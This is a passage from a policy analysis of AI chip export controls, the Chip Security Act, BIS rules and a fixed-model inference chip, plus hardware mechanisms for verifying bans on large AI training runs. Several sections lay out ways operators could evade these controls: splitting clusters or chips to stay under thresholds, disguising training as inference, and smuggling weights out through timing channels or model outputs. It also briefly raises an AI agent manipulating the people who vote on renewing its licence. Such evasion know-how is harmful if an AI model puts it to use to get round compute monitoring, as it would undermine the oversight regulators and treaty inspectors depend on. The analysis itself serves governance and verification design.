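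The most useful provision for tracing may be the one that would let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chip. Commerce wouldn't have to create this registry. The provision mentions locations and users but not models, so a fixed-model chip could be in the registry without any indication of which weights it contained.

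The bill also lists things it does not direct Commerce to do, including requiring a kill switch, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), or a location feature that needs physical changes to hardware. The security requirements don't apply to a foundry that only manufactures the chips, to chips inside the United States, or to products not designed or marketed for data centres.

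Supporters sometimes overstate this list. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics of an earlier version, says the bill bans kill switches. But the list begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", so the bill just doesn't order Commerce to require them. A company could still build a kill switch, and the bill leaves Commerce's other export-control powers unchanged.

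If the bill keeps its June timetable and the president signs it this month, Commerce would have to publish draft rules around September 2027 and final ones by December 2027. It could add stricter requirements later, after a further study due within two years. It could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they overburdened American companies and several other conditions were met.

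### From May 2025 to the defence bill

Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties, including Illinois Democrat Bill Foster. A 2025 text of the bill published by the House Select Committee on China defined covered products by export category. The June 2026 text adds "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", which could cover chips that don't meet those categories' technical limits.

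In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. Huizenga said that technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry had improved the text, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*.

By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill already included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Support grew that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that US officials suspected that a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose missing GPUs Nvidia could not account for, was working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. They add that Nvidia's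 chief executive had acknowledged a relationship with her.

Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval on 3 December. According to people familiar with the talks, negotiators had made only minimal changes to the three bills and expected to release the finished package within days. None of the three was law on 5 December, because Congress still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills are much more likely to pass this way than in a separate vote.

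### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in private was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

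A sponsor's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software for checking locations is "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia has since decided to require some foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence. The two positions are also less contradictory than they sound, because working software may still raise too many false alarms.

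Trade associations wanted the technology tested at global scale before any law took effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it. Introducing the technology in stages would be a sensible answer, and the June text allows this because requirements can vary by region.

Companies already carry out audits, so a law that accepts them is hard to call "infeasible". Cost is a better argument against it. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. Supporters reply that without tracking, the government will block sales to countries where smuggling is common. Their argument gained support in November, when the Commerce Department imposed new licence requirements on five countries, citing the risk of diversion.

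### Sales to China, whistleblowers and rented computing power

The other two bills in the defence package restrict what companies may sell. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Eastland describes a block of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as a permanent ban. The bill would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The Match Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. By limiting China's ability to make advanced chips, it could also leave someone with stolen weights fewer places to have a fixed-model chip made.

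The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which is separate from the package, passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that it would give whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of any fines resulting from their information. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. This seems an inexpensive way to find the false end-user statements that have made paper records unreliable so far, since someone inside the company often knows they are false.

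Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without bringing chips into China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, explain that such remote use is hard to regulate because existing rules were designed for shipped goods. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would extend export-control powers to cloud services.

Without waiting for that bill, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other embargoed countries, more than a certain amount of computing power.

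The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, the speed score used in US export rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which implies around 16,000 points per chip. Data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. A customer might still avoid it by renting small amounts from several unconnected companies. Tang and Tran's working group thought that if a customer could split a job between ten clusters, regulators might need a limit ten times lower to catch it.

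The rule should also create better records. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters are expected to keep evidence of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. If a data centre won't provide this evidence, its refusal is a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before shipping. These records could help an investigator identify the company renting a rack of chips.

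Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with an exception for certain American companies. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a list of companies that US exporters generally can't supply without a licence.

All these measures apply to chips in certain export categories or to particular buyers, regardless of which model a chip runs.

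### The speed score of an HC1

The main category for AI chips is 3A090. BIS rewrote it in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), partly to simplify the calculation, after a company complained that only a small group of experts could understand the original rules. The category gives each chip a score for total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

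A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

The HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second, and each token takes roughly 8 billion multiplications, one per weight:

17,000 × 8 billion = 136 trillion per second

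The HC1's weights have only 3 or 6 bits, so the bit length probably depends on the numbers that they multiply. If those have 8 bits, the score is

2 × 136 × 8 = 2,176

The main threshold is 4,800 points. A chip with only 1,600 points can also qualify if it has at least 5.92 points per square millimetre, which stops designers from replacing one large chip with several small, fast ones. The HC1 measures 815 square millimetres and has about 2.7 points per square millimetre, or roughly 2,200 in total, so it meets neither test. Its score is about a seventh of an H200's, even though it answers a single user around 74 times as fast, because the score measures arithmetic and does not account for the time a GPU spends fetching weights.

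There is also a lower tier for data-centre chips, with somewhat lighter rules. It starts at 2,400 points for a chip with at least 1.6 points per square millimetre, or at 1,600 points for a chip with at least 3.2. The HC1 misses it by only about 10 percent, so small changes in the assumptions matter:

| Speed | Bit length | Score | Points per mm² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 tokens per second | 8 | 2,176 | 2.7 | Outside the category |
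| 20,000 tokens per second | 8 | 2,560 | 3.1 | Lower tier |
| 17,000 tokens per second | 16 | 4,352 | 5.3 | Lower tier |
| 20,000 tokens per second | 16 | 5,120 | 6.3 | Main tier |

The 20,000 figure is close to the highest speed that a reviewer saw in the public demonstration.

These scores are minimums, because they are based on the chip's observed performance, while the rule uses its theoretical peak. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token passes through 32 layers of weights in sequence. If every layer has its own circuits and the chip handles one token at a time, 31 of the 32 layers are idle at any moment. A chip that could keep all the layers busy with other conversations would do up to 32 times as much arithmetic, for a score of about 70,000, more than four times that of an H200.

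The HC1 may not be able to do this. It might already use its layers in parallel, or doing so might overheat it. But an exporter can't tell from the advertised speed, and would need AMD's engineers to give the maximum number of multiplications the circuit could perform.

### Does multiplying by a constant count?

A chip designer could also make a legal argument that the true score is much lower. The rule defines the operation as D = A × B + C and refers to the "inputs" of the multiplication. In a fixed-model chip, only one number is an input, because the weight is part of the wiring. Some constant multiplications, such as 0.375x, need only shifted wires and an adder, so the designer could argue that they are additions.

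The counting method would matter most for a design like that of Liu and colleagues, which sorts a neuron's inputs by weight before multiplying. Each neuron has 2,880 products in the underlying mathematics but only 16 multiplications in the circuit, so a company that counted the multiplications would lower its score 180-fold compared with a regulator's count of the products.

BIS would probably count all 2,880. The formula describes a computation, and the chip produces the same result as a GPU that carries out every step. The category also expressly includes chips built for a single application and chips that compute inside their memory. Counting fewer would let a company avoid the controls by finding a more efficient way to do the same computation, and BIS is very unlikely to have intended that.

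Nobody appears to have asked BIS to settle this publicly. Exporters usually classify their own products, but they can request an official classification. AMD would be wise to request one before it sells fixed-model chips abroad in large numbers, and a published answer would also help its competitors.

### What tracking would mean for fixed-model chips

The Chip Security Act would cover the HC1 if BIS places it in either tier. If BIS doesn't, the phrase "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" might still cover it, because an HC1 sits in a data centre and does the same job as a GPU serving Llama 3.1 8B. But the export rules are largely about who can develop advanced AI, and an HC1 can't train anything. The argument against coverage seems stronger when the chip contains a small public model, but it would be less convincing if the chip contained a secret, leading model.

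| Deployed copy | Would the June text require checks? |
|---|---|
| H200 in a Malaysian data centre | Yes |
| HC1 card in a Malaysian data centre | Only if it falls in a listed category or Commerce considers it equivalent |
| HC1 card in Ohio | No, because the chip is in the United States |
| Clinic's box with a fixed-model chip, in France | No, unless its maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres |
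| Talking toy | No |

A covered HC1 would probably need visits by an inspector. Commerce couldn't use the act to make AMD add a secret key and a signing circuit for location checks, because that would require physical changes to the hardware. A company statement would be enough only if it came from a company that keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A cloud provider that runs its own HC1 cards could sign one, but AMD couldn't sign one for cards it had sold.

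The November rule on rented computing power has a similar gap. It counts only chips in the listed categories towards its limit of 12 million points, so if the HC1 is outside them, a data centre could serve Chinese customers from any number of HC1 cards. If the cards did count, at 2,176 points each, about 5,500 would reach the limit. The gap hardly matters for a public model, since those customers could run it themselves.

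### The foundry rule

A different rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is more likely to affect fixed-model chips, because it applies at the factory and doesn't start from a speed score. TSMC can't easily tell how fast a customer's design will run, and the customer can lie about it, so the rule gave foundries simple tests for recognising risky orders and tightened the vetting and reporting of new customers.

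Under the rule, if a foundry makes a logic chip on an advanced process (roughly 16 nanometres or below), BIS presumes that the chip belongs in the main tier of 3A090 and is meant for data centres. Chips in that tier can need a licence for export to anywhere in the world (Federal Register, 2025). The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the finished package has few enough transistors.

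The January 2025 rule set that limit at 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for packages without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a GPU's processor. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, which is over all three limits. So BIS presumes that the chip is a top-tier accelerator, although its speed score may be less than half of what that tier requires.

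For AMD this should make little difference, because it was on BIS's original list of approved designers. A start-up could have more trouble. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain groups of allied countries can't become authorised, and gives Israel as an important example of an excluded country. If an Israeli company without approved status designed its own version of the HC1 and had TSMC make it, TSMC would need a licence to ship the chips anywhere, even to the company itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the November rule left some designers with fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are headquartered.

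A transistor limit is easier to check than a speed score, but a designer can work around it. At the HC1's density, 30 billion transistors hold about 4.5 billion weights. Two separately packaged chips, each containing half of Llama 3.1 8B, would have around 27 billion transistors each. If this option is open to the designer, the pair would do the same job as an HC1 with each chip under the limit. Chips made on a 28-nanometre process, which would be enough for a talking toy, are outside the presumption.

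The rule helps with tracing copies, which its drafters may not have intended, because it makes foundries collect information about customers at the point where a fixed-model chip receives its weights. If BIS also required designers to supply a hash of the weights file with each mask order, the same paperwork would link the customer to the model.

### Exporting a chip and exporting its weights

The November 2026 rule formally removed 4E091, a US export control category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight both report. Such a category might seem to apply to an HC1, because exporting the chip also exports the model in it. BIS created 4E091 in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced. The category covered the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had not published them.

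An exporter therefore doesn't need a licence under 4E091 for weights, whether they are in a file or built into a chip. The category wouldn't have covered Llama 3.1 8B anyway, because Meta had published it. General restrictions, such as those on supplying weapons programmes or companies on the Entity List, still apply to whatever the export rules cover.

If a future government restored the category, it would have to decide whether a chip counts. Export law normally classifies a product by what it is, and an HC1 is hardware. Its buyer can use the model but can't easily extract the weights, which is a good reason to treat the chip differently from a file. But governments control weights to keep others from using a powerful model, and the buyer of a chip can use it immediately.

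The control would probably take effect before any chip existed. To have a chip made in Taiwan, an American developer first has to send the weights, or a layout that contains them, to companies abroad. This exports the weights as data, so 4E091 would have applied if the model was advanced and secret. A government that wanted to know which models were going into chips could require a licence or a simple notification at this stage, when it would have one file to check instead of 200,000 chips.

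### Rules outside the United States

European law is more useful for identifying a model than for finding a chip. The EU's export rules require licences for certain advanced electronics, but they don't seem to include anything like the Chip Security Act's location checks. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems whether the model is loaded from a file or built into a circuit. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as some medical devices, the maker's technical documentation must describe the forms in which the system is sold, including software embedded in hardware. If the clinic's box were high-risk, a regulator could demand the documents and learn which model it contained, but not where a particular box had gone.

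China's rules would help more with the health-advice website. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have to register their services, and the regulator has told app operators to display the name and registration number of the model they use. Since September 2025, providers also have to put a hidden label in generated files to identify who produced them. A site that followed these rules would have named its model. An operator who wanted to stay anonymous would presumably ignore them, and text copied from a screen does not include the hidden label.

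Beijing also decides which foreign chips may enter the country. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approves imports selectively and sometimes requires buyers to purchase Chinese chips too. This gives Chinese officials a list of legal importers, though they have little reason to share it with an American investigator.

Countries that host large data centres may have the most useful records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Investigators looking for smuggled GPUs could then compare the local figures with customs data. However, an operator asked only about GPUs could truthfully omit HC1 cards, which are not GPUs.

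## Hardware features that limit or report what a chip runs

Export rules can affect who gets a chip, but not what the buyer runs on it. An inspector at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations in an AI data centre leave no physical traces to tell them apart. Researchers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into AI hardware to report on or restrict its use. Most exist only as designs. A fixed-model chip already restricts its use in one way, because nobody can load another base model onto it.

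Most of the proposals aim at training, because large training runs produce the most capable new models and need thousands of chips.

### Licences and off-switches

A licence here is a signed message that lets a chip keep working for a limited time or number of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which a GPU drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires.

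Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block does a job that the chip needs, such as routing data, and works like this:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. This is the licence.
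3. The block checks the signature with a public key in its wiring and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's results become useless.

The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie prefers this design to an "off" signal because nobody could reliably send one to a smuggled chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. An honest owner whose network fails could carry licences to the chip on a storage device.

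The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

To unlock the chip, a thief would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose each edit has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the chip intact. The chance that the chip survives 5,000 edits is

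0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1 percent. But the calculation assumes that the thief has to defeat the blocks one at a time. Someone who stole the authority's private key, or found a flaw in the shared design, could defeat them all at once. Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip and using different keys for different batches.

In *Part II* of a report on hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest a quicker version for existing accelerators. The manufacturer would add the licence check to the firmware, the basic software that it signs and installs on the chip. This needs no new hardware, but a physical attack could defeat it more easily.

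Petrie also imagines licences that allow only certain model weights to run. A GPU with such a licence would temporarily behave like a fixed-model chip.

### Limits on connections

During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. Running a finished model requires far less communication, because a single group of chips can generate a response and send out only the text. Limiting traffic between groups would therefore hinder training much more than use.

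Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. Inspectors could enforce this with network equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing the operator's code. But a strict limit on the outside connections might allow text and not images or video.

The limit would have to be very strict. Ansari mentions a proposal to allow less than 1 gigabyte a second outside the group. A model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so at that limit two groups could exchange all the weights in about 20 seconds. The sites in the INTELLECT-1 training run synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and at that interval the exchange would take less than 1 percent of the time.

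*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that a limit of 100 kilobits a second is achievable within a year. At that speed, the same exchange would take about 18 days, but the connection could still carry around 3,000 tokens of plain text a second.

Developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and Ansari cites research that reduced the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100. After another reduction of that size, each exchange would still take more than four hours at the stricter limit. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A strict limit would probably work for some years, but a limit of 1 gigabyte a second may already be too loose.

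### Signed reports of the workload

A chip could also sign a report of what it has run. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) hope such reports could show how much computing a developer used, or which data, without revealing the model. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their arithmetic operations and network traffic. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a report when the chip's owner is dishonest.

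Inspectors could instead measure power use and network traffic from outside. In cooperative data centres, software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart think a government could fool many such methods, for example by making its training 20 percent slower so that it resembles inference.

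Repeating some of the work is a stronger check. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the chips did the declared work during those hours. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a prohibited training run.

That is a demanding standard. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H200 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, it reaches the limit after about 700,000 chip-hours:

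10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 700,000

A data centre with 10,000 H200s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so the operator would have to account for more than 99 percent of them.

### Tamper-protected processors

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) add a second processor that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. In the strongest version that Petrie and Aarne describe, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this "guarantee processor", so it can block a prohibited job as well as report it. It also doesn't depend on the accelerator's own measurements. The guarantee processors in a cluster could, for example, count operations together and stop a training run at an agreed total.

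A protective enclosure surrounds both the accelerator and its guarantee processor. For reporting, the enclosure only needs to show visible signs of tampering. To enforce a promise about future use, it must permanently disable the accelerator when someone breaks in. Otherwise, a country could sign an agreement and later remove the guarantee processors. The rules can change only with the approval of parties named in advance, such as a group of governments.

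Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding this to the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then stay useful for leading-edge training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the manufacturers had started in December 2026, the new chips would have displaced the old ones between August 2030 and November 2034.

It would be faster to add the processor to existing servers, perhaps in place of the network card. Scher and Thiergart think one such version could be ready in less than two years. However, an attacker could more easily separate an added part from the accelerator.

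### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose leaving the chips alone and recording the traffic on every cable between the data centre and the outside world:

1. A gateway device computes hashes of all the data that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
2. The operator stores the data itself.
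3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and that the declared work would have produced it. The inspector learns only the result.

Optical splitters give the operator and the inspector copies of the signals that the other's devices send, so neither has to trust the other's equipment. The operator can therefore confirm that the inspector receives only hashes.

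The operator might hide messages in the timing of the data or in unused fields, so the gateway sends everything on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields. Hiding information in the model's answers is harder to prevent. Because reruns don't match perfectly, the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and the operator could use these to smuggle out about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to

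200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

In the worst case, an operator who used every answer for smuggling could get a secretly trained one-terabyte model out of the building in 2.3 days. Perfectly repeatable answers would prevent this, so fixed-model chips might suit this method well if tests show that they always give the same answer to the same input.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The method fails if the operator has a hidden radio link, and it can't reveal a secret training run whose results never leave the building.

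In the health-advice example, if the site's data centre had kept such records, the regulator could ask the operator for the data behind the hashes from the time of the complaint. Finding the dangerous answer in that data would prove that the answer had left the building, which a fixed-model chip alone can't show.

### How ready these features are

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcement. It gives each mechanism one of four readiness ratings. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means only engineering remains. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it.

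| Feature | What it would show or stop | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and off-switches in the chip | Stop a chip whose owner can't renew the licence | Requires R&D |
| Connection limits | Stop many chips from training together | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative in the chip |
| Signed workload reports | Show what software ran | Near-term for ordinary commercial security, requires R&D for treaties |
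| Operation counters | Show how much computing a chip did | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Shows or stops whatever the agreed rules cover | Requires R&D |
| Recording of inputs and outputs | Shows whether traffic matches the declared work | Not in the taxonomy |
| Fixed-model chip | Stops anyone from loading another base model | Not in the taxonomy, but the HC1 exists |

The mechanisms that work today are mostly administrative, such as cloud companies' billing records and export controls. They may be enough for a government that regulates companies at home, but a treaty between rivals needs stronger evidence. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least mature.

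Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification. Four require R&D: operation counters, proof of how a model was trained, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) and off-switches. The other two are physical inspections, which are possible now, and controls on the chip supply chain, some of which already exist. A treaty could therefore start with inspections and add hardware later.

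If governments wait, however, they may lose the chance to require such features, because they can do so only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects this leverage to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. On Petrie and Aarne's slower estimate, FlexHEG would arrive after the earlier date even if manufacturers started immediately.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and manufacturers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

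### The limit built into a fixed-model chip

A fixed-model chip needs no licence, key or guarantee processor to prevent it from running other base models, but it reports nothing about who uses it or for what. A maker who wanted more control could add Petrie's security blocks, 10,000 of which would use less than 1 percent of the HC1's transistors.

The restriction also prevents the chip from doing most of the work of training. In each training step, the model processes some text, a backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and the computer changes the weights. The HC1 can do only the first part, and only with its original weights. After one step, the model in training has different weights, so the chip can no longer run it.

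An architecture-fixed chip like Exstill's restricts training less, because its owner can change the weights. The owner could calculate the changes on GPUs and load the new weights onto the chip for the next training step. Processing the text is about a third of the arithmetic in training, so such chips could in principle do up to a third of the work, though slow loading might make this impractical.

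Fixed-model chips can still help with training in other ways. The most obvious is producing data. At 17,000 tokens a second per card, 1,000 HC1 cards could write 15 trillion tokens in about ten days, roughly as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A developer could then train a new model on that text using GPUs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a new model with 8 billion weights would take

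6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

This is below the level at which Scher and colleagues propose a ban, but far above 10²², the level at which developers would need approval. Writing the text on the HC1s takes another 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Even if the treaty counted those, the total would be 9.6 × 10²³, still just under the level for a ban.

A model trained only on answers from Llama 3.1 8B would probably be no better than Llama, so it would be of little concern. The same method would be more worrying with a chip that contained a leading model, because the chip's owner could transfer many of that model's abilities to a new model without having the weights.

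Another possibility is to train an adapter. This usually needs the backward pass, so a developer would do it on a GPU, using a copy of the base weights, and load the result onto the chip. If the weights are secret, the chip's owner could instead change the adapter slightly, test it, and keep the change if the answers improve. A test with 10,000 tokens of answers would take an HC1 about 0.6 seconds, so one card could try almost 150,000 changes a day. It is unclear whether this would teach the model anything dangerous, but it means the whole system can be trained even though the base model cannot.

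### AI use under a ban on large training runs

If governments agreed to ban large training runs, each would have to prove that its data centres weren't secretly carrying them out, because most chips that run AI can also train it. *Article VII* of the draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require owners to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors couldn't verify. This could shut down many useful services, but chips that can't train AI could keep running.

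Scher and Thiergart made this argument in 2024 for "inference-only chips", meaning chips that nobody could practically use for training, and MIRI repeated it in March 2026. MIRI says that existing inference chips, such as Groq's, may not meet that standard. Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could use other chips for the training steps that inference-only chips can't perform. They also expect development to take at least two years, followed by mass production.

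Nobody appears to have applied the argument to fixed-model chips, but it seems to fit them better than it fits other inference chips, because moving the missing steps elsewhere doesn't help when the chip can't load the updated weights. The HC1 already exists, although only with a small model. Whether a ban could safely exempt such chips depends on what happens to the GPUs they replace, where the chips are, and which models they contain.

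GPUs replaced by fixed-model chips could undermine the ban. A company that uses 8,000 of its 10,000 H200s to serve customers could move those customers to fixed-model chips, then use the freed GPUs to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in less than four days. The treaty would have to require owners to give up the replaced GPUs or place them under guard.

A foundry that no longer needs to make GPUs for inference could also use the spare capacity to make GPUs for training. A treaty could limit this by restricting high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which chips like the H200 depend on. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the HC1, a fixed-model chip, needs neither, so these restrictions need not stop production of fixed-model chips.

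The draft treaty would need an exception for new fixed-model platforms. Article VIII restricts research that makes AI more efficient to use or advances the manufacture of AI chips, and developing such a platform might do both.

Data centres that mix HC1 cards with general-purpose accelerators would be hard to monitor. A thousand H200s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about a month while using roughly one megawatt. At a site where HC1 cards already draw 100 megawatts, that would raise electricity use by only about 1%, which would be hard to detect from the meter. Exempting only buildings that contain no general-purpose accelerators would be safer, and inspectors could confirm this by looking at the hardware.

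The exemption would be a mistake if the model in the chip were itself dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that limits on training matter less once dangerous systems exist, because governments then have to control their use. An HC1-style chip would make that harder because it works without reporting to anyone. The treaty would have to require approval of each model before the mask maker received the weights.

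A test at that point could still miss some of what the model can do, because a model often solves harder problems when it can generate more text before answering, and a very fast chip can generate that text quickly. Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that US policy has focused too much on training hardware, because running models is becoming an important driver of AI progress. If the chips contained a model that could do AI research, a ban might stop large training runs while people used the chips to find ways around it. Evaluators should therefore test the model with long reasoning, tools and hostile adapters. However, MIRI says that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

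The argument for fixed-model chips is therefore fairly strong for modest, well-tested models in buildings without GPUs, and weak for leading models. Connection limits could achieve something similar with existing GPUs, probably sooner. But they need constant monitoring, whereas a fixed-model chip still can't train a new base model after the inspectors leave.

### Keys, security flaws, costs and other suppliers

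Whoever issues licences could misuse them. A government that could switch off chips abroad might do so in a trade dispute, and the chips might be running a hospital's software. Ansari considers this objection political rather than technical, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't remotely shut down anyone's reactor.

Petrie proposes dividing the power to sign licences among several governments. If a licence needed signatures from three of five governments, no single government could issue or block one. But any three could still cut off the other two, so a country outside the majority would have little reason to accept the arrangement.

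*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people affected by an AI agent decide whether to renew its licence. Each person contributes to one side in a special currency, and the mechanism adds the square roots of each side's contributions and squares the sum. Five supporters who give 4 each get (5 × 2)² = 100 points, while one opponent who gives 36 gets only 36, so many small contributions can beat one large one. The scheme is not meant for catastrophic risks, and the agent might manipulate the voters. A fixed-model chip without a licence avoids the question of renewal, but only because nobody can switch it off remotely, even with good reason.

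Extra circuits can also introduce security flaws. A thief who copied the licence key could unlock chips, and someone who destroyed every copy of it could disable them all. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places. The security blocks would store only a public key, so taking one apart would not reveal any secret.

Unlike the location checks that the CAIS Action Fund defends, FlexHEG has to inspect the chip's workload. Petrie and Aarne would publish the design so that outsiders could look for back doors. CNAS (2024) notes that Apple and Google already use similar hardware features in iPhones and data centres. This shows that customers will accept such features, but not that the features could withstand a government that has the chip and a laboratory. Ansari argues that they don't have to, as long as attacking a chip costs companies more than complying, and a government's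 attack leaves evidence.

Nobody has a good estimate of what these features would cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in normal circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level political support. For an H100, which Astral Codex Ten prices at $40,000, that is $400 to $8,000. Faults could cost more than the parts, since a defective security block could stop a customer's work.

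Finally, buyers may prefer chips without such features. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will find a way around any single point of control. O'Gara and colleagues, like supporters of chip tracking, reply that the features could keep exports open. That gives a customer in Malaysia who wants the best Nvidia hardware a good reason to accept them, but the incentive weakens as Chinese alternatives improve.

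Even without any such bargain, buyers might accept the restrictions of fixed-model chips if the chips are cheaper and faster to run. But a developer who wants to train a model would buy GPUs instead, so fixed-model chips would limit training only where governments also controlled the supply of general-purpose accelerators.

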